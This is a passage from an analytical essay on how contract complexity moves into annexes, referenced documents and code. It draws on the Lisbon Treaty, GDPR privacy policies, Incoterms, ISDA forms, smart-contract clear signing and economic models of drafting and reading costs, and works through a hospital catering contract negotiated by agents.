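Software can replace an agreement's written terms altogether. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. Its organisers explained the terms in ordinary English but stated that the code prevailed over any explanation. Investors put in about $150 million. In June, an attacker noticed that the program paid out a withdrawal before it reduced the investor's balance, requested the same money repeatedly, and took almost a third of the fund. Very few people could have found the flaw, even though every investor could have read the code. If the caterer's software calculates the hospital's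 bill, that software is part of the operative text too.

A vague standard leaves the detail to a court. Merger agreements commonly let the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse effect", usually without giving a figure. In 2018, a Delaware judge wrote a 246-page opinion finding that the German company Fresenius could abandon its purchase of the drug maker Akorn, whose earnings had dropped by 86% in a year. Vagueness can be worthwhile, since the parties pay to work out the detail only if they end up in a dispute. But it makes a contract look simpler than it is, as the phrase about "appropriate adjustment" for cold meals does.

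With patience, a reader can count the words in annexes, referenced documents, definitions and side letters, but the total doesn't measure how much a committee or a judge still has to decide.

### The European constitution and the Lisbon Treaty

The treaty that Sarkozy wanted to change began as an attempt to make the European Union easier to follow. In 2001, its leaders declared that the institutions "must be brought closer to its citizens", as the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Third Report* recalls. They set up a Convention under Giscard d'Estaing, which drafted a constitution to replace the earlier treaties with a single text. Twenty-five governments signed it in October 2004, but it needed every country's approval. French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005, although 18 countries had ratified it or nearly done so by 2007.

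Germany, which chaired the Union's meetings in the first half of 2007, reopened the question in confidential talks. *EU Reform* (Miller, 2007), a briefing for British MPs, describes a list of questions that Germany reportedly sent to the other governments. The list included questions about using "different terminology without changing the legal substance" and about replacing the full text of the Charter of Fundamental Rights with a short cross-reference that had the same legal value. The evidence is imperfect because the wording comes from the website of UKIP, a party that wanted Britain to leave the Union. A German spokesman denied that the chancellor had sent such a letter. The British foreign secretary acknowledged that a document had circulated but told MPs that it had played no real part in the discussions.

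Whatever part it played, the governments did much of what the questions suggested. In June 2007, they agreed to put most of the 2004 text into the existing treaties as amendments, drop the word "constitution" and the article on the flag and anthem, and leave the Charter in a separate document. The result became the Lisbon Treaty.

An amending treaty is mostly a list of instructions to insert or replace words in other treaties, so readers need those treaties open alongside to follow it. EU Referendum's *The new treaty* (2007), a post on a blog hostile to the EU, counted 277 pages in the July draft: 145 of main text, 69 of binding protocols and 63 of declarations, with 296 amendments in all.

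Even people who wanted the treaty thought it unreadable. Giscard d'Estaing called it a "catalogue of amendments" that the public could not understand. Riccardi's *Valery Giscard d'Estaing speaks about Lisbon treaty, Britain's distancing itself* summarises an interview in which Giscard also said that almost every word about the institutions was the same as in the constitution. Giuliano Amato, former vice-chair of the Convention, told a London conference that leaders had "decided that the document should be unreadable", according to Transblawg's *EU reform treaty / EU-Reform-Vertrag* (2007). He said this would help the British prime minister argue that no referendum was needed.

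In *Of mice, men and the language of EU reform*, an article for the think tank that co-hosted the conference, Brady (2007) objects that Amato was joking. But Amato had reason to mean it. A month earlier, a group he led had published an alternative treaty of 70 articles, meant to be "concise, accessible and readable". The group achieved this partly by putting the other changes into two protocols, so the readable version also relied on annexes.

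Brady also counts about 20 significant changes from the constitution, some of them very important, such as a British protocol limiting the effect of the Charter. But The Independent reported that the Commons European Scrutiny Committee found the new treaty's framework "substantially equivalent" to the old one. The committee's *European Union Intergovernmental Conference* (2007) has an annex of about 22 pages that matches provisions of the two treaties.

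The table compares the size of the constitution, as given in CVCE's *The Constitutional Treaty of 29 October 2004*, with that of the treaties as amended by Lisbon. The comparison is a rough check on how much law the governments moved and how much they removed.

| | Constitution of 2004 | Treaties after Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 448, including the Charter | 413 in two treaties, plus 54 in the Charter |
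| Protocols | 36 | 37 |
| Annexes | 2 | 2 |
| Declarations | 50 | 65 |

The total number of articles rose from 448 to 467. This 4% increase means little because articles vary so much in length, but there is no sign that the whole text shrank. Governments had spread a similar amount of law over three documents instead of one.

No rule about length or plain wording caused this. According to Giscard d'Estaing, the main aim was to head off referendums by avoiding constitutional vocabulary. So the form of a text can affect who gets to approve it as well as how well they understand it. If the hospital's manager had to approve only contracts worth more than £500,000, the agents could avoid her by splitting a £540,000 contract into two of £270,000.

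### The Irish votes

Ireland held a referendum anyway, and on 12 June 2008, 53.4% of voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty. Flash Eurobarometer's *Post-referendum survey in Ireland* (2008) covered 2,000 people in the three days after the vote. Not knowing enough about the treaty was the most common reason for voting No, at 22% of all the reasons No voters gave. Among people who had not voted, 52% agreed that they had not fully understood the issues. Millward Brown IMS, which surveyed 2,101 people for the Irish government in late July, found that 42% of No voters cited a lack of knowledge, information or understanding. The gap between 22% and 42% probably overstates the difference in opinion, because the earlier figure is a share of reasons and many people gave several.

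Curtin, in *The Irish “No” to the Lisbon Treaty*, concludes that voters were objecting to a "deliberately unintelligible Treaty" and not to the Union itself. That may be too simple. "I didn't know enough" is an easy answer to give an interviewer, and some people were wrong about what the treaty contained. Millward Brown IMS found that No voters were far more likely to believe that it included conscription into a European army. Voters could also read the treaties in their amended form, which the Union had published in May, instead of working through the amendments. Still, it is reasonable for approvers to refuse a text they cannot follow, and the drafters gained less from an unreadable treaty in a country that had to vote on it.

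Before the second vote, in October 2009, the Referendum Commission, the official body that explains referendums, sent every home a much shorter guide than it had in 2008. According to the Commission's *The Lisbon Treaty 2009 Report* (2010), many voters had found the detailed 2008 guide hard to understand, although a government survey rated it the most useful guide available. Anybody who wanted more could get an extended version online, by phone or from public offices. In a poll after the campaign, 57% said the short guide had been helpful. Only about 650 people in the whole country ordered the extended guide by phone, accounting for just over 60% of the phone line's 1,085 calls.

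About two-thirds of voters said Yes. In a July 2009 poll, 60% of voters claimed at least some understanding of the treaty, against 21% at a similar point in 2008. The shorter guide cannot explain that rise, because it reached homes only in September. A year of argument had presumably taught people more than any booklet. The Yes vote also followed an economic collapse, a better Yes campaign, and guarantees to Ireland from the other governments on matters such as tax. The text of the treaty had not changed, and the guarantees were in another document outside it.

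### Privacy policies after the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to explain what they do with personal data in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form" and in plain language. It also lists what they must explain, including why they use the data, on what legal basis, who receives it, how long they keep it and how to complain. Anyone can check whether a notice omits an item on that list, but people can disagree about whether it is concise.

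Privacy policies got longer around the time the GDPR took effect. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz et al., 2019) tracked 6,579 websites, drawn from the 500 most popular in each EU member state. The average policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,044 in March 2018 and 3,603 at the end of May 2018, just after the GDPR deadline. The total increase was 68%, or about six more minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal et al., 2020) compared versions of 6,278 English-language policies and also found that they had become considerably longer. However, the 470 people surveyed for that paper thought the policies of European sites looked better than before.

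Privacy policies seem to have become harder to read as they have grown longer. Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, collected more than a million policies from archived web pages. Over two decades, the policies doubled in length and their median reading level rose by a full school grade. Wagner (2023), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, found a similar trend from 1996 to 2021, especially after new privacy laws took effect.

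Policies were lengthening years before anyone drafted the GDPR, which makes it harder to say how much of the growth the law caused. The timing is still good evidence of some effect, since the average length grew by 18% in the two or three months leading up to and around the deadline. Websites outside Europe are a poor comparison group because many international companies rewrote one policy for everybody. Policies on those websites grew too, so subtracting that growth would understate the law's effect. The GDPR probably accelerated an existing trend, most likely because it lists what policies must contain.

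Some of the extra length is existing complexity that moved into the text. Companies were already sharing data and keeping it for years, and the law made them write this down. People have more to read, but the arrangements they are subject to may be no more complicated than before.

Companies also moved complexity behind links. European regulators had encouraged "layered" notices, in which a short first page leads to more detail. In January 2019, the French regulator fined Google €50 million, partly because users sometimes needed five or six steps to find essential information scattered over several documents. Enforcement can also make policies longer. WhatsApp added detail to its European policy after the Irish regulator fined it €225 million in 2021 for not properly explaining how it used data.

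### Whether complexity ever shrinks

The computer scientist Larry Tesler argued that every program has some complexity that nobody can remove, so either the developer or the user has to deal with it. People sometimes apply a stronger version of this argument to contracts and laws, claiming that rules only move complexity around.

Testing that claim requires a measure of the whole operative text before and after a rule, wherever the parties keep it. The result could be a displacement rate:

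displacement rate = complexity added outside the covered text ÷ complexity removed from the covered text

If the 25-page limit removes 15 pages from the hospital's contract and 12 reappear in a new annex, the rate is 12 ÷ 15, or 80%. The strong claim is that the rate is always at least 100%. Pages are a poor unit for the same reasons they make a poor cap, so it would be better to count the conditions that affect each payment. A researcher would also need similar agreements that the rule did not cover, and some way to score the questions the parties had left to a court.

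No study seems to do all of this. The Lisbon table covers the whole text, but it is a single case in which no complexity rule applied. The privacy studies cover thousands of websites, but they measure only the policy, not the documents it links to. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, come closer to finding causes. They report that the median annual report of American listed companies grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, and trace most of the growth to new disclosure requirements. This shows that rules can add complexity, but not whether other rules can remove it.

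Some rules have removed complexity from the agreement itself. Until 2017, a European phone contract needed a separate set of prices for calls and data in other EU countries. The Union then abolished most of those charges, so contracts no longer needed the price lists. They kept a "fair use" condition for people who use a cheap contract from one country while living in another, which is much shorter than the lists.

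The American credit card law of 2009 is a better test, because researchers checked whether banks made up for lost fees with other charges. Among other things, the law barred banks from charging a fee for exceeding the credit limit unless the customer had agreed to it, and most banks dropped the fee. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) studied 160 million accounts and found that the law's limits on fees saved customers about $11.9 billion a year, with no sign that interest charges rose to compensate. The study measured what customers paid and not the text of their contracts, so banks may have complicated the contracts in ways that cost customers nothing.

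The closest thing to a count of the whole text comes from British Columbia, which decided in 2001 to cut its regulatory requirements by a third within three years. Officials counted every obligation in the province's laws, regulations, policies and forms, so they could not meet the target by moving an obligation from a law into a form. *Cutting Red Tape in Canada* (Jones, 2015) reports a cut of 37%. Jones worked for a small-business lobby that favours such cuts, and the ministries did their own counting. The count also gave trivial and burdensome obligations the same weight. But even if the true figure was only half as large, the strong claim would be false.

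These rules either banned a particular term or counted obligations wherever officials kept them. The hospital could likewise ban minimum payments instead of limiting the number of pages. The caterer's agent would then probably ask for more than £5.00 a meal, to cover the risk of empty beds. Some of the burden would move into the price, but the manager can read a price, compare it with another caterer's and refuse it.

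## Rules for annexes, references and standard terms

The hospital can ban a term by name only if it knows in advance that it doesn't want that term. It needs general rules about annexes and referenced documents to cover everything else the agents might move out of the 40 pages. In an example with invented lengths, the national food-safety standard has 60 pages, the caterer's price list has four, and all 12 referenced documents total 180 pages, not counting a program that calculates the monthly bill. At two minutes a page, the manager would need six hours to read them.

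### Rules against displacement

Counting referenced documents towards a page cap works badly. The food-safety standard alone is more than twice as long as a 25-page limit allows, and the easiest way for the agents to comply would be to stop mentioning it. Counting referenced documents towards a cap on conditions does less harm. If at most four conditions can affect the monthly bill, a 60-page standard about fridge temperatures probably adds none, while a price list with a weekend rate and a small-order surcharge adds two. However, whoever lists the conditions for the hospital then has to search all 12 documents as well.

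Referenced documents also refer to other documents. If each of the 12 refers to five more, and each of those refers to another five, the contract brings in 12 + 60 + 300 = 372 documents. The hospital could allow only one step, so that a document binds the parties only if the contract itself names it. This may leave gaps. For example, the food-safety standard might rely on a second standard for measuring the temperature of a meal, and without it the parties could disagree about how to measure. The agents can fix this by naming the second standard in the contract, but they have to find out which of the 60 documents matter.

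Another rule settles which text prevails in a conflict. For the hospital, the order could be the key-facts document, then the contract, then the referenced documents. Such a clause is easy to write, but it does not affect a charge that appears only in the caterer's general terms. The higher-ranking text can also be less safe. If the contract allows chilled meals at 8°C and the standard requires 5°C, the 8°C limit applies, so the stricter text should prevail on safety. The clause should also bar referenced documents from setting their own order, since a caterer's general terms may well include a line giving them priority over everything else.

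The harshest rule voids any term the approver was not shown. English judges did something close to this in *Interfoto v Stiletto* (1987). An advertising agency borrowed 47 photographic transparencies from a picture library and returned them about two weeks late. A condition on the delivery note set a late fee of £5 a day for each one, and the library billed the agency £3,783.50. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the fee because the library had not done enough to draw attention to such an onerous term, and awarded a much smaller sum.

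A fixed rule like this would tempt a hospital that regretted the deal to claim it had never seen a term, so the agents would need to record what they showed the manager. The rule helps against hidden documents but does little about long ones, since the caterer's agent could comply by attaching all 180 pages to an email.

### Static and dynamic references

A *static reference* fixes one edition of a document, such as "the 2025 edition of the food-safety standard", and later editions have no effect unless the parties amend the contract. A *dynamic reference* follows later changes, usually through a phrase like "as amended from time to time". A dynamic reference to the price list would let the caterer raise its prices by editing the list.

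American federal agencies must use static references when they incorporate outside documents into their regulations. *Incorporation by Reference* (Office of the Federal Register, 2018), 1 CFR Part 51, limits incorporation to the edition that the office's director approved and excludes "future amendments or revisions". To adopt a new edition, the agency must publish a notice, amend the regulation and file a copy of the new text.

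Several other parts of the federal rules would suit the hospital. Agencies must state the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, make clear that it is a requirement, and explain where to get a copy, according to *What is the proper language of incorporation?* in the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations. They must also summarise the document when they publish the rule. The director considers whether the document is complete and easy to handle, and presumes that an agency's own publications are unsuitable. That presumption is worth copying because a party that refers to its own document could usually have put the text in the contract.

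Static references go out of date. The federal workplace rule on overhead cranes has pointed to a 1967 design standard for decades. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (1979) introduced new procedures partly so that officials could list all approved documents and keep them up to date. A reference in a one-year contract is less likely to become outdated, but a food-safety standard could still change in March after an outbreak, and nobody would want the caterer to follow the old one until December.

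The choice between a static and a dynamic reference should depend on who controls the document. A dynamic reference is fairly safe if an independent public body writes the standard and the hospital would have to follow new editions anyway. If one party controls the document, the reference should be static, and a change should need the manager's approval.

Dynamic references need a duty to give notice of changes, but notices take up her time. If each of the 12 documents changed four times a year, she would get 48 notices and would probably stop reading them. The agents could limit the notices to changes that affect what the hospital pays, what it has to do or how it can leave, and describe each change in one sentence. If she doesn't reply to a proposed change in a document the caterer controls, the old edition should stay in force. Otherwise, the caterer's agent would benefit from sending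 notices when she is busy.

### When moving text out helps the reader

Some referenced documents make a contract easier to understand. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) first published its Incoterms in 1936, according to ICC's *Incoterms® rules*. The current set has eleven three-letter terms, each standing for ten articles on the seller's obligations and ten on the buyer's. These articles cover who arranges transport, who pays for what, and when the risk of loss or damage passes to the buyer. The terms work for domestic sales as well as exports.

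Suppose the caterer delivers chilled meals by lorry, and its delivery conditions fill six pages. The agents could replace most of them with "DPU", the hospital's address and "Incoterms 2020". DPU stands for "delivered at place unloaded", so the caterer bears the risk until the meals are off the lorry. Under DAP, "delivered at place", the hospital's porters would have to unload them. The ICC reports that choosing the wrong term is one of the most common problems, so the manager needs to know what the letters mean.

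If someone needs an hour to learn a standard delivery term properly and 12 minutes to read six pages of delivery conditions, learning the term starts to save time after five contracts. A purchasing department would sign that many quickly. For a manager who signs one supply contract a year, reading the six pages might be less work, unless a colleague already knows the term.

The letters also don't cover many matters that ICC says the parties must settle elsewhere, including how and when the buyer pays, who owns the goods, and most of the consequences of delay. DPU therefore doesn't settle who pays for meals that arrive cold. ICC also warns that leaving out the year can cause problems, because a judge has to know which version applies. ICC renamed the 2010 term DAT to DPU for 2020, so a person who learned the older set could be confused by the new one.

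Banks and their clients do something similar with a much longer document. The ISDA Master Agreement is a standard form that sets the legal and credit terms for all derivatives trades between two parties. The parties leave the form unedited, write their choices and changes in a separate Schedule, and record the price and dates of each trade in a Confirmation. In a swap contract on the website of the British lender OSB, the Schedule prevails over the form, and the Confirmation prevails over both. Someone who knows the form can read just the Schedule and the Confirmation, where any departure from the standard terms should appear.

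Even the negotiated part is now partly standard. Training slides from ISDA (2025) describe a library for the Master Agreement with 42 clauses in more than 130 variants, built from a review of over 3,000 agreements. Negotiators can choose among about three variants of each clause instead of writing their own. A hospital could give its agent a much smaller library, and the manager would see which variants the agents had chosen and any clauses from outside the library.

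These examples suggest when a referenced document should be exempt from a length cap:

- Anyone can read it without paying.
- Each version has a date or number, and the contract names the version or says that it follows later ones.
- Many agreements use it, so learning it once pays off.
- Both sides know it, or have someone who does.

The federal presumption against incorporating an agency's own publications by reference suggests also requiring that neither party control the text. The caterer's general terms of business are probably on its website, with a version number, and apply to all its customers. But the hospital has never studied them, and the caterer wrote them to protect itself.

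Standard terms also spread mistakes. Under ISDA's old definitions, the backup for days when nobody published Libor was to ask large banks for quotes. This might have worked for a short interruption, but not for the permanent end that regulators planned, and an enormous number of contracts had the same gap. To fix it, a firm could sign up once to the ISDA 2020 IBOR Fallbacks Protocol and amend its contracts with everybody else who had signed up. If a thousand hospitals' agents used one clause library with a bad minimum-payment clause, the hospitals would all overpay in the same month, and they would need a similar way to fix it.

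### Code as a referenced document

Most approvers can't read code, and in cryptocurrency this has cost people a lot of money. To approve a transaction on the Ethereum blockchain, a person signs it with a *wallet*, an app or small device that holds their keys. Many transactions are instructions to a program (a "smart contract"), and the wallet often shows them as strings of numbers and letters. People in the industry call approving a transaction in this form "blind signing".

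In February 2025, staff at the crypto exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of its wallets. According to the research firm Four Pillars, hackers had altered the website the staff were using so that it showed a normal transfer while sending their signing devices a message that would replace the wallet's program with one the hackers controlled. The hackers took about $1.5 billion. The devices couldn't show the instruction in a form the staff would understand, so the staff relied on the website.

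Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, announced the Ethereum Foundation's support for an open standard that is meant to end blind signing. Its core is a format for describing transactions, which Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, first proposed and which is still a draft. An app's developer writes a description file that lists the program's address on the blockchain, its functions, and how to display each value. When somebody is about to sign, the wallet does the following:

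1. It checks that the transaction is going to an address listed in the file.
2. It computes a four-byte code from the function's name and input types in the file, and checks that the transaction starts with the same code.
3. It reads the amounts and addresses from the data that the person is about to sign.
4. It puts them into a sentence, such as "Send 100 USDT to cyberdrk.eth", where USDT is a digital token worth about a dollar.

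The amounts on the screen therefore come from the transaction itself, but the words around them come from the description file. If a developer labels a function "Log in" when it gives away the user's tokens, every check above will pass. A companion proposal, *ERC-8176*, would let auditors and wallet makers sign a statement that a description is correct, and each wallet would decide whose statements to trust. Four Pillars points out that nobody has a clear incentive to check the descriptions.

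Some other weak points resemble those of ordinary references. Many programs on Ethereum are upgradeable, so the owner can replace the code while the address stays the same. The description then depends on a dynamic reference and can become false without anyone editing it. A transaction can also contain an instruction to a second program. If the wallet has no description for that program, it may show only a *hash*, a short code computed from the data, and the signer can't tell from it what the instruction does. Castillo and colleagues also warn that wallets look up token names from outside sources, so a worthless token could appear as USDT.

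The signer also has to see the true description. Hackers who control a computer can make its screen show anything, so Four Pillars thinks clear signing could have stopped the Bybit theft only if the staff had read the description on their separate signing devices. Most programs don't have a description yet. On 7 May 2026, the public registry had 346 descriptions from 44 projects, while Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* discusses covering millions of contracts. Withdrawing a bad description may not warn signers enough. In the forum discussion *EIP-7730*, one participant wants wallets to distinguish a program that nobody has described from one whose description reviewers removed as malicious.

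The agents can make the reference to the hospital's billing program static by recording a hash of the approved version. If the caterer changes even one character, the hash will no longer match. The manager should also see the program's results for cases she already understands, such as £45,000 for a month with normal food prices and £48,600 for a month with high ones. The program could get these cases right and others wrong, so the written terms should prevail over the code, unlike at The DAO. Checking that a program follows its written terms in every case requires other tools, some of them based on AI.

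### The hospital's 12 documents

The table applies these rules to the hospital's contract. All the documents are newly invented except the food-safety standard, the price list and the billing program.

| Document | Pages | Who can change it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-safety standard | 60 | Public body | Dynamic, with notice of important changes |
| Allergen guidance | 20 | Public body | Dynamic, with notice of important changes |
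| Hospital diet guidance | 25 | Public body | Dynamic, with notice of important changes |
| Method for the food price index | 5 | Statistics office | Static for the method, dynamic for the monthly figure |
| Delivery conditions | 6 | Caterer | Replace with "DPU", the address and "Incoterms 2020", and add a clause on cold meals |
| General terms of business | 14 | Caterer | Remove, and let the caterer's agent propose any clause it needs |
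| Insurance policy | 30 | Insurer | Replace with a sentence on the minimum cover |
| Price list | 4 | Caterer | Copy into the contract |
| Complaints procedure | 3 | Caterer | Copy into the contract |
| Terms on patients' data | 5 | Caterer | Copy into the contract |
| Site rules for contractors | 8 | Hospital | Static, with the caterer's consent to changes |
| Billing program | Code | Caterer | Static, with a recorded hash and worked examples |

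The three documents that the agents copy into the contract add 12 pages, or 24 minutes of reading. The manager already knows the site rules, and a few sentences replace 50 pages. The other 110 pages are public documents that she will not read. She depends on the hospital's catering or safety staff to know them, and a small clinic without such staff would be signing on trust.

The caterer's agent would lose the protection of 14 pages of general terms, some of which may have been reasonable, such as a limit on what the caterer pays if a strike stops deliveries. The agent can propose that limit as a clause in the contract, where the manager would see it and it would count towards the cap. It might ask for a higher price if she refuses.

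A trade association of caterers could try to get round these rules by publishing the same 14 pages as an industry standard. The text would then be public, versioned and widely used, and no single caterer would control it. To prevent this, the hospital should list the standard documents it accepts before the negotiation starts, while there is time to read them, and treat any other document as part of the contract.

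## Estimating what a cap costs

If a cap works and the agents don't move the surplus terms elsewhere, they have to drop them, and some of those terms were worth having. The loss is easiest to see in a contract with a single condition. Suppose a meal is worth £10 to the hospital. It costs the caterer £6 to supply in normal times, which have a probability of 0.8, and £14 in a food shortage, which has a probability of 0.2. (These round numbers are invented and replace the £5 price for the moment.)

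If the caterer must always deliver, each meal makes the two sides £4 better off in total in normal times and £4 worse off in a shortage, when the caterer spends £14 on a meal worth £10 to the hospital. On average, the deal is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = £2.40 a meal. With a clause that releases the caterer during a shortage, it is worth 0.8 × 4 = £3.20. A rule that bars the clause therefore loses 80p a meal, a quarter of the value. If the hospital orders 108,000 meals a year, the annual loss is £86,400.

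The price doesn't change these totals, only how the two sides split them. With the clause and a price of £8 for each delivered meal, each side gains £1.60 on average. If the hospital bars the clause and the price stays at £8, the hospital's gain rises to £2.00, because it gets meals during a shortage for less than they are worth, and the caterer's gain falls to 40p. A cap can therefore look attractive to the party that asks for it even though it reduces the total gain. The caterer would presumably want a higher price in return. At £9.20 the caterer would be as well off as it was with the clause, and the hospital would gain 80p.

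The estimate depends heavily on the £10, which has to measure how much better the meal is than what the patients would eat instead. In a shortage, the alternatives may be scarce too. If a meal were then worth £16, supplying it at a cost of £14 would make sense, and the release clause would lose 0.2 × £2 = 40p a meal. The agents may have good data on food prices, but somebody at the hospital has to judge what a hot meal is worth on a ward.

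Dropping a clause also costs less if the parties have another way to reach the same result. At a price of £8, the caterer loses £6 on every meal it delivers in a shortage, and the hospital gains £2. Both would be better off if the caterer paid the hospital between £2 and £6 to cancel the meal. If the agents can agree on this during the shortage, at a cost of £1 a meal in time and delay, barring the clause loses an average of 20p a meal instead of 80p. The law can have a similar effect. If a caterer that fails to deliver owes the hospital only the £2 it lost, the caterer will pay that and be £4 better off than if it had delivered.

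### From one clause to thirty

The same calculation works for any clause:

value of a clause = probability that it applies × gain when it applies

The gain from a clause is how much better off the two sides are, taken together, with it than without it. A cap costs the total value of the clauses it keeps out. The release clause is worth 0.2 × £4 = 80p.

How much value an agreement loses under a cap depends on whether a few clauses hold most of it. Suppose the best clause is worth 8, the next 4, then 2, and so on, halving each time. The total is 16, and a three-clause cap keeps 14 of it, or 87.5%. If the same total is spread evenly over 100 clauses, a three-clause cap keeps only 3%.

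The table applies this to a contract with 30 conditional terms, like the hospital's, under a cap of four and a cap of ten.

| How the 30 clauses share the value | Share the best 4 keep | Share the best 10 keep |
|---|---|---|
| Each is worth half as much as the one before | 94% | 99.9% |
| The second is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on | 52% | 73% |
| All are worth the same | 13% | 33% |

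Evidence from real contracts would help show which row is most realistic. In every row, the percentages refer only to the value that the clauses add. A contract with no conditions still feeds the patients, and in the shortage example it keeps three-quarters of the total value.

Valuing clauses separately and adding up the results gives the wrong total when the clauses interact. For example, the hospital's right to order fewer meals is worth nothing while the minimum payment stands, so an agent ranking clauses individually would drop that right first. If the cap then removed the minimum payment as well, the hospital would want the right back. The agents should therefore compare whole sets of clauses. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten clauses from 30, which is manageable for software that can estimate each set's value.

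### When a clause is not worth reading

A clause belongs in the contract only if it is worth more than it costs to write and read. If agents can draft it for almost nothing, the only significant cost left is reading it.

That cost grows with the number of clauses already there. Suppose the manager's time is worth £1 a minute, and she needs ten minutes to understand a condition plus two minutes to check it against each earlier condition that affects the same payment. If all the conditions affect the monthly bill, the first costs £10 and the thirtieth costs £68. All 30 would take her 19.5 hours, and ten would take a little over three. She could get through 11 in a four-hour afternoon. The minutes are invented, but the pattern is general, so a clause worth £50 a year is worth adding to a short contract but not to a long one.

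An agreement takes a person's time, and it may also harm her if it contains a clause she hasn't understood. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, models this as a game. One party offers an extra clause, which is either sincere (good for both) or misleading (good only for the party that wrote it). The other party can accept the clause unread, reject it unread, or make the effort to read it and find out which kind it is.

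Suppose a sincere clause would gain the hospital £50, a misleading one would cost it £1,000, and reading the clause properly takes an hour, worth £60. The manager won't read it, because the hour costs more than the most she can gain. Accepting it unread pays only if more than 95% of such clauses are sincere, and if the caterer's agent knows that she accepts clauses unread, it does better by writing a misleading one. So she refuses, even if the clause is sincere and would have gained the caterer another £500. Rasmusen argues that the prospect of refusal also deters people from proposing such clauses. A cap that bars this clause costs nothing, because the parties would not have agreed to it anyway.

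If the party offering the clause can commit to offering only sincere clauses, the manager can accept without reading, and both sides get the full gain.

### What writing costs do to a contract

Other economists have concentrated on the cost of writing contracts. In *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, Battigalli and Maggi (2002) show that when it is costly to describe the parties' circumstances and behaviour, the best contract may leave things out in two ways. It has *discretion* if it doesn't describe the parties' duties in enough detail, as when the hospital's contract leaves the choice of vegetables to the caterer. It has *rigidity* if those duties don't vary enough with events, as when the contract requires delivery even in a shortage.

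A cap on words pushes the agents towards both rigidity and less detailed descriptions of the food, since conditions and descriptions both use up words. A cap on conditions pushes them only towards rigidity, because they can still describe the food in as much detail as they like.

Their later paper, *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008), models parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can write new terms at any time. The cost of a contract is proportional to how much detail it contains. In the 2004 version of the paper, the parties can handle each task with one conditional clause, a new "spot" clause every period, or a single clause without conditions. For the hospital, these might be a price that follows the food index, a new price every month, and a fixed price all year.

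A conditional clause can be the best choice here because the parties write it only once, even though spot clauses avoid the need to describe future events. This result depends on how the model counts writing costs. In an older model by the economist Ronald Dye, each possible circumstance the parties provide for adds a cost, so a series of spot contracts is always better if there are enough circumstances. For example, a sentence that ties the meal price to the food index is one short description but covers hundreds of possible prices. Its writing cost is low under Battigalli and Maggi's method and very high under Dye's.

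This is another reason for a cap to count events rather than possible prices. A cap on prices treats the index clause as Dye would, and could lead the agents to set a new price every month. The manager would then have 12 small approvals to make each year instead of one clause to approve.

Sometimes it is better to amend the contract when a problem arises than to include a clause for it. Suppose the manager needs ten minutes to understand the shortage clause in advance, and ten minutes to approve a one-off amendment during a shortage. The clause saves her time if she expects more than one shortage in the year. With a 0.2 chance of a shortage each month, she should expect 2.4. The contract can leave out a flood that closes the kitchen once in 20 years, unless the caterer could use the emergency to demand a much better deal.

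### Fine distinctions and small costs

Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *Contractibility Design*, a working paper, ask how finely a contract should distinguish between levels of performance. Applied to the hospital, their model works as follows:

1. The hospital decides what evidence it will be able to produce about the caterer's performance.
2. It offers a list of promised performance levels, each with a price.
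3. The caterer, which knows its own abilities better than the hospital does, picks one and does the work.
4. The hospital can impose a large penalty, but only if the evidence proves that the caterer didn't do what it promised.

The hospital pays *front-end* costs before the work starts, to think ahead and draft terms that distinguish levels of performance, and *back-end* costs afterwards, to prove what happened. Corrao and colleagues show that any front-end cost, however small, makes it best to have a limited number of levels, even though performance can vary continuously. If there are only back-end costs, the best contract has infinitely many levels, however large those costs are.

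The reason is that as the gaps between levels narrow, the gain from adding a level shrinks faster than the cost of drafting it. Suppose the contract leaves a gap of width *t* between two levels, and the hospital considers adding a level in the middle. A caterer whose ideal level lies in the gap is off by at most *t*, which costs an amount proportional to *t*², and the share of caterers in the gap is proportional to *t*. The gain from the new level is therefore proportional to *t*³. The drafter has to distinguish every action in the upper half of the gap from every action in the lower half, so the drafting cost is proportional to *t*².

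If adding a level in a gap of size *t* brings a gain of 10*t*³ and costs *t*², then at *t* = 1 the gain is 10 and the cost is 1, so the level is well worth adding. Halving the gap divides the gain by eight but the cost only by four. The gain and cost are equal at *t* = 0.1, and below that the hospital should stop adding levels. If drafting became ten times cheaper, it should stop at 0.01. The contract would then have about ten times as many levels, but still a limited number.

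Back-end costs are different because the hospital pays only to prove what the caterer actually did, and the terms the hospital chooses influence what the caterer does.

Corrao and colleagues also show that their upper limit on the number of levels doesn't depend on the "stakes", by which they mean how much an extra unit of performance is worth. They offer this as a reason why billion-dollar contracts still contain phrases like "best efforts". But in their formula, multiplying every payoff in the deal by ten would make the main part of the limit about ten times larger, so a bigger contract can justify finer terms.

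Their results cover levels of performance, not outside events such as a food shortage, so they don't directly show how many of the hospital's 30 conditions are worth keeping. The results also assume that the party offering the contract chooses terms to maximise its own profit.

### Whether cheap drafting makes contracts complete

A *complete* contract specifies what happens in every possible case. Rinehart considers whether AI could produce one in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. If front-end costs keep contracts coarse, cheaper drafting with AI should make them more complete. But he gives several reasons this might not happen, including limits on computation and the difficulty of proof. He doubts that data logs or an AI system's explanations would meet legal standards of evidence.

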